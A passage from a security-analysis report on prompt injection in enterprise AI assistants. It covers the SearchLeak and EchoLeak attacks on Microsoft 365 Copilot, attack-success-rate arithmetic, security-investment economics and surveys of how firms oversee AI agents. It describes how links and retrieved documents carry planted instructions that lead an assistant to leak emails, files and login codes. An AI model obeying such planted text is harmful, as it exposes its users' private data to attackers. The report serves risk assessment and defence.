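A year later the same product had a similar problem. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain of three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search that could have let an attacker steal emails, meeting details, company files and one-time login codes. The victim had to click one link, and The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) points out that the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, which security filters were unlikely to flag.

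The first of the three flaws involved the LLM. Text in a link's parameters, the part of a web address that carries data to the site, reached the assistant as a prompt, which Varonis calls Parameter-to-Prompt Injection. The other two were classic web bugs. One let an attacker insert formatting code into a page at the right moment, and the other made a server send requests for the attacker. Reddy and Gujral also put the Teams service used in EchoLeak in this last category, so in both attacks a Microsoft server helped send the data out.

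SearchLeak therefore repeats EchoLeak's combination of a model that follows the attacker's instructions and conventional flaws that let data out, but the instructions reached the model differently. EchoLeak's came from a document that the search had retrieved, and a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have ignored them. The same model might well have followed SearchLeak's, because they arrived where the user's own request belongs. A website that lets a link submit a prompt in the user's name has a design problem that better models can't be expected to solve. On this evidence, SearchLeak supports the first explanation rather more than EchoLeak does.

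Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), released on 4 June, classifies the flaw as command injection, a category that predates LLMs. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, and that Microsoft has since mitigated it.

### Why one per cent can be a lot

Suppliers and researchers often measure a model's resistance to attack by its attack success rate, the share of test attacks that succeed. Even a rate of 1 per cent can leave an organisation exposed, because an attacker who fails can try again and needs to succeed only once.

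If each of an attacker's n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent, that chance passes 50 per cent at the 69th attempt and reaches about 63 per cent at the 100th.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
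| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Willison has this in mind when he rejects products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. The 5 per cent of attacks that such a product misses must still persuade the model, so the top row of the table overstates how often they succeed. But an insurer that receives thousands of emails a week can't rely on attackers giving up after ten attempts.

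Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chances. Suppose the 1 per cent is an average over many deployments, of which one in a hundred always falls for the attack and the rest never do. Sending the same firm more emails then gains the attacker nothing. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. The deployer may also notice the failed attempts. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and the failures could reveal it early. Logging helps less if the attacker can buy the same product and practise on their own account.

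### Newer models

One objection is that this evidence is getting old. Ravia identifies Copilot's underlying model as GPT-4, and the 11 real attacks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses all date from 2024 or 2025. If newer models resist planted instructions far better, the weakness may be a temporary defect of early products. The table can also support this view. If the success rate per attempt falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. A firm that detects and blocks attackers before they reach 100 attempts might reasonably be satisfied with that.

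*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defences within and around the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, although the work it cites concerns jailbreaks, a different problem from emails that redirect an assistant. It argues that these defences are not enough on their own, because a model has to interpret what its user wants before it can judge whether an action is authorised, and ordinary language is often ambiguous. A handler who tells the claims assistant to "sort out" a claimant's request may or may not have approved a payment. The model may also act differently when it runs again on the same input, or when an attacker changes the wording slightly. The paper proposes that a separate program check every action against explicit rules, much as an operating system checks what each application tries to do, so that a mistake by the model doesn't lead to an unauthorised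 payment.

The paper goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The support is mainly historical. Researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models resistant to manipulated pictures, and attackers repeatedly defeated the defences. Tests of LLM defences have so far tended to produce similar results. But these failures don't prove that a reliable defence is impossible, and the paper lists as an open question whether anyone can build a practical LLM that provably separates instructions from data. The claim that the weakness lies in the model is therefore well supported for the models that firms have deployed so far, but less certain for all future ones.

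A better score doesn't automatically transfer to the insurer's system either. Suppliers publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A rate measured with one attempt per attack means something different from a rate measured after a hundred, and a rate for the supplier's complete product may depend on filters the insurer won't have. The test also covers only the attacks the testers thought of. EchoLeak's email got past a classifier built to catch such attacks because it didn't look like the ones the classifier had learned to recognise.

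Supporters of the objection could fairly ask why an assistant should have to be perfect when insurers employ claims handlers, who can also be fooled by an email. One answer is that handlers differ from one another and talk to their colleagues, while every copy of an assistant has the same weaknesses, so a message that works once may work thousands of times before anyone notices. The acceptable success rate for attacks also depends on how much harm a successful one could do. A 0.1 per cent chance per attempt may be tolerable if an attacker can obtain at most one capped payment, but the same rate could make the model a very bad choice for an account that can open every policy file.

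## The case that firms accept the risk knowingly

A firm can also know about the danger and go ahead anyway. The warnings were public, and an insurer didn't need to understand how an LLM works to see that an assistant able to open every policy file might leak one. In a survey reported in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 62 per cent of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. People who think firms choose this knowingly disagree about whether the choice is a bad one. Critics blame incentives that reward a firm for launching early while other people bear much of the harm from a breach. Defenders think early deployment is often a reasonable risk, because waiting has drawbacks too.

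### Incentives to launch early

Suppose a rival insurer starts settling small claims within minutes. The claims director can show the board how many customers have left for the rival, while the security team can only describe a breach that may never happen. The pressure to deploy has limits, though, since most insurers EIOPA surveyed hadn't yet put generative AI into production.

Part of the loss from a breach falls on customers. If the assistant leaks a claimant's medical report, the insurer pays for the investigation and whatever compensation the law requires, but the claimant still suffers the loss of privacy. Economists call harm to people outside the decision an externality, and a firm that counts only its own losses will tend to buy too little protection. Claimants can't easily correct this by choosing a more careful insurer, because they can't see which files the assistant's account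 can open.

Responsibility inside the firm may also be unclear. The claims department asked for the assistant, the IT department built it, an outside supplier provides the model and the security team reviews it. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, told Help Net Security that the business leader who approved the use should be responsible for the outcome, but that security teams become responsible by default when a firm names nobody else. The person who benefits from the launch is then not held responsible if there is a breach.

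Nandakumara also explains that firms put off restricting an agent's access because it is hard to say in advance what a new agent needs, and nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. They plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." Most respondents in the survey agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls. Illumio sells products that limit access, and respondents who chose two other controls may still have had such a definition. Even so, the answers fit the claim that firms know what they should do and postpone it.

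### Normalization of deviance

A firm's caution may also fade after it deploys a system. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which disintegrated 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals were meant to stop hot gas escaping from the shuttle's booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers could learn how the seals had performed only after a shuttle returned, when they made repairs such as adding heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against launching below 53°F, but they lacked the data to persuade managers, and it took off at 36°F. Vaughan called this the normalization of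 deviance, in which an organisation departs from a safety rule, nothing goes wrong, and the departure becomes normal practice.

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in an essay that Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) quotes at length. Rehberger argues that firms let unreliable output trigger important actions, usually without harm, and gradually drop human checks because "it worked last time". In the Illumio survey, 70 per cent of respondents said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. This fits Rehberger's pattern, although some firms may have dropped approvals because the systems had improved.

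Suppose the claims assistant has a 5 per cent chance of a breach in any month. The chance of at least one breach in a year is then about 46 per cent, so the insurer is slightly more likely than not to have a year without one. After such a year, its managers might raise the limit on automatic payments, and after another they might stop checking the draft replies. Each change would increase the damage an attack could do, and a year without a known breach is poor evidence that either change is safe. Lilli's database flaw went unnoticed for more than two years. NASA's engineers could at least inspect returned boosters, whereas an insurer with incomplete logs may not know that an attack has succeeded. Attackers, unlike the cold weather that affected the boosters' seals, also search for weaknesses, and more of them may try as the assistant gains access to more money.

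Vaughan's work challenges the view that firms accept the risk knowingly. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, rejects the standard view of managers as "amoral calculators" who break rules whenever they expect the gain to exceed the penalty. She had expected to find such managers at NASA, but she told Columbia Magazine that she "found something completely different": NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and consistently followed it. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes her conclusion that engineers and managers together developed a view of the situation that "allowed them to carry on as if nothing was wrong".

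Vaughan accepts that researchers have repeatedly found more rule-breaking in organisations under competitive and economic strain, but she objects that this correlation doesn't show how anyone made the decision. In one review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, the researcher found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Some managers do calculate, as Ford's executives did when they compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto car with a figure for the lives that its accidents would take. But if most LLM deployers resemble NASA, a firm may be more likely to accept the risk knowingly at its first launch than at its tenth, when the staff no longer think of the system as risky. Heavier penalties would then have less effect than critics hope, because they deter people who are still weighing the risk.

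### The cost of waiting

Defenders begin with what a firm gives up by waiting. Suppose the assistant would save £50,000 a month in handlers' time, and the insurer estimates a 10 per cent chance each year of a breach that would cost £2 million. Waiting six months would forgo £300,000 in savings and avoid about £100,000 in expected losses. The delay makes sense only if the insurer uses it to reduce later losses by more than £200,000. Claimants would also wait longer for their money. But the savings estimate deserves some suspicion because it probably comes from the prototype, which answered questions from documents the claims team had chosen.

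A firm can also start small. The insurer could use the assistant on one claim in twenty, cap payments at £200 and keep a switch to turn it off. Its staff would learn which permissions the assistant needs, which they might not learn by waiting. Many deployers in *Measuring Agents in Production* already work roughly like this, with a person who intervenes after a few steps.

However, limiting the trial to selected claims contains the risk only if the assistant's access is limited too. If its account can open every policy file, an email about one of those claims can put all the files at risk. The insurer may recover a fraudulent payment, but it can't undo the harm of a stranger reading a medical report. Turning the assistant off also gets harder once handlers depend on it.

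*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) gives defenders of this view a more general argument. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that computer users are being rational when they ignore advice about passwords, fake websites and browser warnings, though security experts often blamed laziness. His reason was that everyone has to follow the advice all the time, while attacks harm only a few people. Suppose an attack hits 1 per cent of users each year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so advice that takes more than about one second a day uses more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

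Herley made a similar calculation for the payment company PayPal. Its fraud losses were about $8.8 million a year across 70 million active users, or less than 13 cents each. At the American minimum wage, that would pay for about one minute of a user's time, so following security advice should take each user no more than a minute a year. As far as he could tell, every certificate warning that users saw in their browsers was a false alarm.

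The same test could justify some of the insurer's shortcuts. If handlers spend two minutes checking each of 50,000 small payments a year, at £30 an hour, the checks cost £50,000. If they would prevent only £20,000 of fraud, the insurer would do better to check a sample. But Herley's argument applies more to approval prompts than to least privilege, because engineers can restrict an account's access once, without adding to handlers' daily work.

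Herley also points out that banks covered most of the losses from online fraud. American rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days. Users therefore had good reason to reject advice that took effort to follow and mostly saved the banks money. An insurer that ignores security advice because policyholders will bear the loss is making the same kind of choice, and critics object to this. Herley's stronger claim, that some advice costs society more than the attacks, avoids this objection because it includes everyone's losses, but it requires a figure for them. Herley could use PayPal's, but an insurer with a new kind of assistant has no comparable record.

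### The Gordon–Loeb calculation

A firm that has decided to deploy must still decide how much to spend on protection. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, give a standard way to think about this. Let v be the probability of a breach without extra security, L the loss from a breach and z the extra spending. S(z, v) is the probability of a breach that remains after the spending. (Gordon and Loeb also include the probability that anyone attacks. For an assistant that reads a public mailbox, it is simplest to treat an attack as certain.) The expected net benefit is:

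[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending until the last pound reduces the expected loss by exactly one pound. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of formulas for S, this point always comes before spending reaches 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. For the claims assistant, the expected loss is 10 per cent of £2 million, or £200,000. The insurer should therefore spend no more than about £74,000.

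That figure is a ceiling, and the best amount to spend may be much lower. In one simple version, S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. If £50,000 would halve the probability of a breach to 5 per cent, the insurer should spend exactly that. That would cut expected losses by £100,000, for a net gain of £50,000. Another £50,000 would cut them by only about £33,000 more. If halving the probability would cost £200,000, the insurer should spend nothing.

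The ceiling rests on several assumptions:

- The firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average gains and losses, and no possible loss is catastrophic.
- There is one threat and one period, so the firm can't learn as it goes or gain by launching before its rivals.
- Each extra pound reduces the risk, but by less than the pound before it.
- Enough spending can bring the risk as close to zero as the firm likes, but never quite to zero.
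- New security measures have no fixed costs.

Nobody knows how to buy near-perfect protection against prompt injection while the assistant still reads strangers' emails. This may not matter much, because Gordon and Loeb note that, for one of their families of breach-probability functions, the ceiling on worthwhile spending holds even when spending can't remove part of the risk. Fixed costs matter more. If the insurer must spend £40,000 on rebuilding its permissions before any other measure helps, the ceiling rises by £40,000, or 20 per cent of the expected loss. If the fixed cost is large enough, the insurer should spend nothing.

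Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 1/e limit held for every formula for S that met their conditions. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it doesn't. He considered threats that a firm can remove completely for a fixed sum b, using S = v(1 − z/b)ᵏ until spending reaches b. With k just above 2, the best amount approaches half the expected loss, or £100,000 for the insurer. He also showed how to adjust the formula to meet all the original conditions without changing that result. Without a technical requirement about smoothness, k can fall towards 1 and the best amount can approach the full £200,000. Each pound then removes almost as much risk as the one before, so the firm has little reason to stop spending until the risk is gone.

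*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that mathematicians have since extended the 37 per cent rule to many other formulas, but that it can fail for others. Willemson makes the more basic criticism that there is no reason to think either of the original families of formulas describes a real security problem.

For one of those families, a firm may do best to spend little or nothing on protecting extremely vulnerable information, because protection costs too much. This calculation covers how much to spend on protecting information, but not whether to give an assistant access to it. It therefore doesn't by itself justify an insurer launching an unprotected assistant that it knows is easily fooled. The insurer's cheapest protection may be to keep most policy files out of the assistant's reach.

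### Unknown odds and other people's losses

The 10 per cent in this example is invented, and a real insurer would struggle to improve on it. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is "no simple procedure" for finding the probabilities. The worked example in *Investing in Cybersecurity* just has an imaginary manufacturer assign each of its databases a breach probability of 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent. For an LLM system, even a good test leaves a wide range. Suppose the insurer somehow knows that each attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, but doesn't know how many attacks to expect:

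| Attacks in a year | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Ceiling on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | £20,000 | £7,000 |
| 100 | 10% | £190,000 | £70,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | £1.26 million | £465,000 |

The insurer could defend any of these budgets. It may know that attackers can manipulate the assistant and still have very little idea what risk it is accepting. This weakens the claim that firms accept the risk knowingly. It also makes the decision hard to defend as reasonable, since that requires a rough idea of how likely a harmful incident is. A small trial can limit the potential harm, but a few months without an incident won't establish how likely one is.

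Better estimates would still leave out the losses that fall on other people, because the £2 million covers only the insurer's own costs. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the Gordon–Loeb model that adds the losses of outside individuals and organisations. If a breach would also cost policyholders £3 million, the total expected loss is £500,000 and the ceiling rises to about £184,000. The insurer could follow the original formula correctly and never consider spending the extra £110,000 unless a regulator, a court or its customers made it bear those losses.

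## What deployers know and check before launch

The early public warnings explained prompt injection, but to accept the risk knowingly, a firm also needs a threat model that shows what an attacker could do with prompt injection in the firm's own system. Surveys suggest that most large firms now understand the danger in general, but that many can't say what their own systems are doing.

### Interviews from before ChatGPT

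Before LLMs were common in business, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) about attacks on machine-learning models, such as corrupting the data a model learns from or copying a model by querying it repeatedly. At each organisation they spoke to a developer who built models and to the person responsible for security. They chose only organisations with fairly mature machine-learning projects. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government, so one would expect the group to be well prepared.

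All 28 organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on these systems, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools. One security analyst thought the attacks looked "futuristic" compared with phishing emails and malware. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose corrupted training data and none chose flaws in the software that models depend on. Such flaws later affected nearly half of the LLM services that Wang and colleagues found online.

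Many of the security analysts assumed somebody else had dealt with the problem. They expected popular tools for building models to be secure, because large companies such as Google had published them. Ten of the organisations rented their machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the supplier to provide "robust algorithms and platforms".

Two years later Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how they perceived the threat. The number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had faced threats before or expected to become a target. A new kind of system has no history of attacks, so a firm deploying one may see little reason to look for them. Neither study covers prompt injection, so they are better evidence of firms' habits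 than of what firms know about LLMs.

### Why one survey gives 24 per cent and another 64

More recent surveys include direct questions about whether firms check their AI systems, and the answers differ widely. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commissioned the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covers a representative sample of UK businesses and charities interviewed between August and December 2025. Thirty-one per cent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of those, 24 per cent had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks, which is about 7 per cent of all businesses.

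The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure of 64 per cent for organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37 per cent in 2025. Of all organisations surveyed, 40 per cent review their tools periodically and another 24 per cent assess them once. About a third have no process, even though 87 per cent of respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025.

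Firm size probably explains much of the difference. Most UK businesses have fewer than ten employees, whereas the World Economic Forum counts employers with up to 1,000 people as small and compares them with employers of more than 100,000. In the DSIT survey, 12 per cent of micro businesses reviewed the cyber security risks posed by their immediate suppliers, compared with 48 per cent of large ones. If AI checks follow the same pattern, a survey of large employers would give a far higher figure than a survey of all businesses, even if both asked the same question.

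The two surveys' questions differed, though. The UK figure includes firms that are only considering AI and may have nothing to protect yet. If those firms made up half of the group and none of them had any practices in place, the share among actual users and adopters would be 48 per cent. The UK question was also about managing the risks of using AI, which continues after launch, while the Forum's was about assessment before launch. A firm whose purchasing form includes a few security questions could truthfully claim to have such an assessment process.

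The Forum's figure is probably the better guide for a large insurer, but it doesn't show what the assessments covered. An insurer that assessed its claims assistant only once, when the assistant searched 200 documents for staff, would count among the 64 per cent even if it connected the assistant to the payment system a month later.

How fast firms are improving is also uncertain. Darktrace's *Over Three-Quarters of Security Professionals Concerned About AI Agent Risk* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of organisations have a formal policy for deploying AI securely, down 8 percentage points from a year earlier. Darktrace sells security software and used the same announcement to launch a product for overseeing AI tools and agents, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a decline. But both trends could be real. A firm can review its tools without a formal policy, and the share with a policy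 can fall simply because many more firms have started using AI.

Small firms may neglect AI security because they neglect cyber security in general. Only 30 per cent of businesses in the DSIT survey had carried out a risk assessment that covered cyber security, and a firm that has never assessed its email is unlikely to start with its chatbot. Few small firms will have read the official warnings either. Asked where they looked for security advice, 1 per cent of businesses named the NCSC, which had published David C's warning about LLMs in 2023. The most common source was external consultants and IT providers, at 27 per cent, so what a small firm knows about LLM risks may depend on whether its IT provider has kept up with them.

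### Confidence and visibility

Large firms are more likely to have a policy and a security team, but they may still not know what their agents do. In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers that Illumio's Nandakumara discussed with Help Net Security, 84 per cent claimed they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Both answers can be honest, because an insurer, for example, might know that its assistant connects to the policy files and the payment system without recording which files it opened on a given day.

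Knowledge is also unevenly spread within a firm. The survey behind Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* put IT teams' awareness of the data that agents could reach at 71 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for compliance teams, 39 per cent for legal teams and 34 per cent for executives. Suppose the insurer's IT staff know that the assistant's account opens every policy file, and its compliance officer knows that some of those files contain medical reports. Together they know enough to stop the launch, but they may not realise it, and the executive who approves the assistant may know neither fact.

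Two other surveys describe a similar gap between confidence and practice. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) draws on 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports on a survey of IT and security leaders that the company ran with the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA).

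| Survey | What respondents believed | What they did or found | Company with an interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security (1,100 people) | 84% claimed visibility into AI access | 49% could audit every agent action | Illumio, which sells products that limit access |
| Cloud Security Alliance (418 responses) | 68% were highly confident in their visibility of agents | 82% had found agents they didn't know about | Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents |
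| Cequence Security | 94% were confident that agents had no more access than they needed | 33% gave agents least-privilege access | Cequence, which sells protection for applications and agents |

Of the Alliance's respondents, 68 per cent were confident and 82 per cent had found unknown agents, so at least half must have been in both groups. These firms may have been confident because they had just searched for stray agents, and a firm that searches will find more of them than one that doesn't. The more worrying firms could be among the 18 per cent that found nothing. It would help to know whether respondents were confident before or after the discovery, and whether the agents they found could reach anything sensitive.

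By the same arithmetic, at least 61 per cent of Cequence's respondents were confident about their agents' access but did not enforce least privilege. These firms gave agents broad standing permissions, which some reviewed periodically and others rarely or never. These practices are not equally lax, but even with periodic reviews an agent can have too much access for months. Only 34 per cent of organisations checked whether an agent was authorised at the moment it attempted an action.

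Prototypes that never reach production can be a risk too. Cequence Security reports that firms had indefinitely paused, discontinued or abandoned 31 per cent of their agent pilots, many of which still had working credentials. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21 per cent of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. If the insurer had dropped its claims assistant after the trial, the service account might have remained, unmonitored.

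### What the sponsors sell

Security companies have an interest in most of these surveys, and each survey tends to identify a problem that the company can solve. Token Security sells software that discovers AI agents, and the survey it financed found that firms have undiscovered agents. Cequence checks an agent's authorisation when it acts, and its survey found that most firms don't. Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery software, supported Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), which advises firms to stop assuming that they can prevent incidents and to prepare to recover from them.

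A sponsor can get a useful result without false data by choosing what to ask. Token Security helped to write its questionnaire, although the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. Differences in wording can also produce different results from surveys that ask about roughly the same thing. As many as 84 per cent of respondents claimed visibility in the survey that Illumio commented on, but two-thirds of organisations in the Economist Enterprise study lacked "full visibility" into their agents. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 600 security chiefs surveyed by the security company Trellix said they lacked sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools. A vendor could use these figures to sell software by arguing either that firms are overconfident or that they are worried.

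Surveys of incidents have the same problem. Sixty-five per cent of the Alliance's respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past year, while 95 per cent of the companies in the Trellix survey linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident. As Help Net Security points out, the 95 per cent figure includes any link and doesn't show how many incidents were serious. Headlines can also exaggerate the results. The Alliance announced that 82 per cent of enterprises "have" unknown agents, when respondents had said that they discovered them during the past year.

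Respondents may also be wrong about their own firms. Pogorelec (2026) makes this point in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, about a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne. More than half said their teams' AI systems could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without approval. But the managers were reporting what they believed was running, and nobody inspected the systems.

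There is therefore little reason to trust the exact percentages. The gaps between answers within a single survey are somewhat better evidence, because the same people answered both questions, so differences between samples can't explain them. Respondents also have a reason to make their firms look competent, so the figure of 51 per cent who didn't claim to audit every action may understate the problem.

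The surveys also consistently show that respondents have heard of the danger. In the Economist Enterprise study of more than 800 decision-makers whose organisations run live agents, 90 per cent said they deploy agents faster than their security teams can evaluate or govern them. In Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, EMA's Christopher Steffen says the gap "isn't a lack of awareness", because most organisations have policies but don't enforce them when an agent acts. Pogorelec quotes a manager at a Canadian health-care company who uploads company information to an AI app and says, "I understand the security implications." People like this manager don't need another warning, although they may underestimate what an attacker could do with the information.

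### What teams that build agents do

*Measuring Agents in Production* is a study by university and industry researchers who asked developers how they build agents. It does not promote a security product. The researchers interviewed 20 teams, which had 14 systems in production and six in pilots. They also received 306 survey responses and kept the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. The study ran from April to November 2025. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks and events for people who build agents, so the respondents probably know more about agents than a typical deployer does.

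According to the study, 69 per cent of deployed agents retrieve confidential or sensitive data. All the survey questions were optional, and fewer than 30 people answered this one, so the figure probably represents 20 systems out of 29. Even if those 29 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 83 per cent. Sixty-six per cent of the systems take in users' input as they run, so at least a third must combine confidential data with text from users. If any of those users is untrustworthy, these systems have two of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Employees are the main users of about half of the deployed agents, and outside customers are the main users of another 40 per cent.

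The interviewed teams said they put the quality and correctness of output ahead of security. The interviews are better evidence of the teams' priorities than the survey, which asked respondents to rank challenges and so measured difficulty rather than importance. A team whose agent can't change anything, for example, may find security easy because it has already made a cautious choice. The survey results seem to match the interviews, since 38 per cent of respondents ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their greatest challenge. The paper notes that compliance and user trust came only fourth of five categories, but the questionnaire listed defence against manipulation under system integration and validation, which respondents ranked higher.

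Teams that did act on security mostly restricted what their agents could do. The paper records four methods:

- Six teams let the agent read information but not change anything. One agent, for example, investigates faults and proposes repairs, which engineers then carry out.
- Three teams run the agent in a sandbox, a test environment separate from live systems. An agent that converts old code makes its changes there, and the code goes live only after software has checked it.
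- One team built simplified versions of its production tools, so that the agent can't reach the originals or see how they work.
- One team gives the agent the same permissions as the person using it. The team finds this difficult, because the agent can get around the restrictions when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

A team can apply any of the four methods without understanding how prompt injection works, so a lack of specialist knowledge is a weak excuse for leaving an agent unrestricted. But the counts add up to only 11, so the paper records no use of these methods by at least nine of the 20 teams. Some of those teams may have relied on expert approval of the output, a common practice.

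The most popular method, read-only access, leaves an important gap because the agent can still leak data. A read-only claims assistant couldn't pay a fraudster, but it could reveal a policyholder's medical report. EchoLeak also exposed data without changing any records. Some teams addressed privacy through contracts that forbid the model's supplier to train on their data, but these contracts don't protect against an attacker who sends the agent an email.

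### What RAG developers test

Developers of simpler systems also rate security highly. For *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025), Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners between April and June 2025, at companies ranging from a hotel-software firm to a bank's software developer. Twelve of the 13 projects were still in development or at the prototype stage (below level 7 on the nine-level technology readiness scale). When the practitioners rated the importance of different requirements out of ten, data protection averaged 8.9, the quality of answers 8.7 and security 8.5, but ethics and bias only 5.6.

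Their testing didn't reflect these scores. In most projects, people read the answers and judged whether they were correct and relevant, sometimes using a fixed set of questions. Two projects automated part of this work, and some teams also tracked speed or the number of daily requests. The testing that Brehme and colleagues describe doesn't include attempts to obtain documents a user shouldn't see, although five practitioners named access management as a significant challenge. Others worried about jailbreaking or about someone using the system to collect information on employees.

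The thirteen practitioners came from the researchers' own network, so their answers can't show how common this is, but they help explain how a firm can care about security and still launch an insecure system. A tester can mark a wrong answer with a thumbs-down, but may not recognise an answer that draws on a restricted document. The practitioners also considered security less critical for internal systems, and a team has to revisit that judgement if it later connects the system to customers.

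### What suppliers don't disclose

Suppliers hold some of the information that deployers need. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, using public information and correspondence with the developers up to the end of 2025. Eight of the facts concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. The gaps were largest for enterprise agents, the platforms that firms use to automate business tasks, with 66 per cent of these entries empty, compared with 44 per cent for chat products.

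The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and 23 of the agents had no information about testing by outsiders. A system card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because it doesn't show how the finished agent behaves with its tools, memory and permissions. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. None of these is a platform for automating business workflows, which is what the insurer would probably buy.

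Suppliers of enterprise platforms publish more about compliance. Many hold certificates such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data. The insurer can learn something from these about how the supplier runs its own systems, but not how often a planted email redirects an agent. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for building business agents, is typical. An outside company ran a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in. Staufer and colleagues found no published account of its methods or results, so a customer can't tell whether the testers tried prompt injection.

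The index may overstate how little customers can learn. Staufer and colleagues counted what suppliers publish and didn't test the agents, so an empty entry doesn't show that a supplier did no testing. A large customer might obtain an unpublished test report under a confidentiality agreement. However, only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments when the researchers invited corrections, and a small customer may not get a better response. Many firms don't ask, either. In the DSIT survey, only 15 per cent of businesses, and fewer than half of large businesses, reviewed the cyber security risks posed by their immediate suppliers.

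In 2020 some customers expected suppliers to handle security. The makers of agent-building platforms now generally offer optional safeguards that customers must set up themselves, and they publish little about the protections already built in. Each side can easily assume that the other has secured the system. Staufer and colleagues note that neither side can see the whole system, because the customer can't inspect the model's behaviour and the supplier can't foresee every use. The insurer's supplier doesn't know that the assistant will read strangers' emails while it has access to every policy file. The insurer knows this, but it can't learn from the supplier's publications whether the assistant would obey instructions in those emails, and would have to send test emails to find out.

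## How far attackers have exploited deployed systems

The insurer could use test emails to find out whether an attacker could redirect its assistant, but not whether anyone is likely to try. Public evidence about attacks comes in three grades. In a demonstration, researchers carry out an attack to prove that a weakness exists. In an attempt, somebody aims hostile text or code at real systems, whether or not it works. In a confirmed loss, investigators have established that an attacker took data or money, or did damage.

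Writers often fail to distinguish between these grades. Freestone (2026) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that the technique is "now being executed against production AI systems in the wild", citing research by Google and the security company Forcepoint. The two companies had found web pages with instructions planted for AI systems, but neither identified a system that had followed them.

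### What researchers have demonstrated

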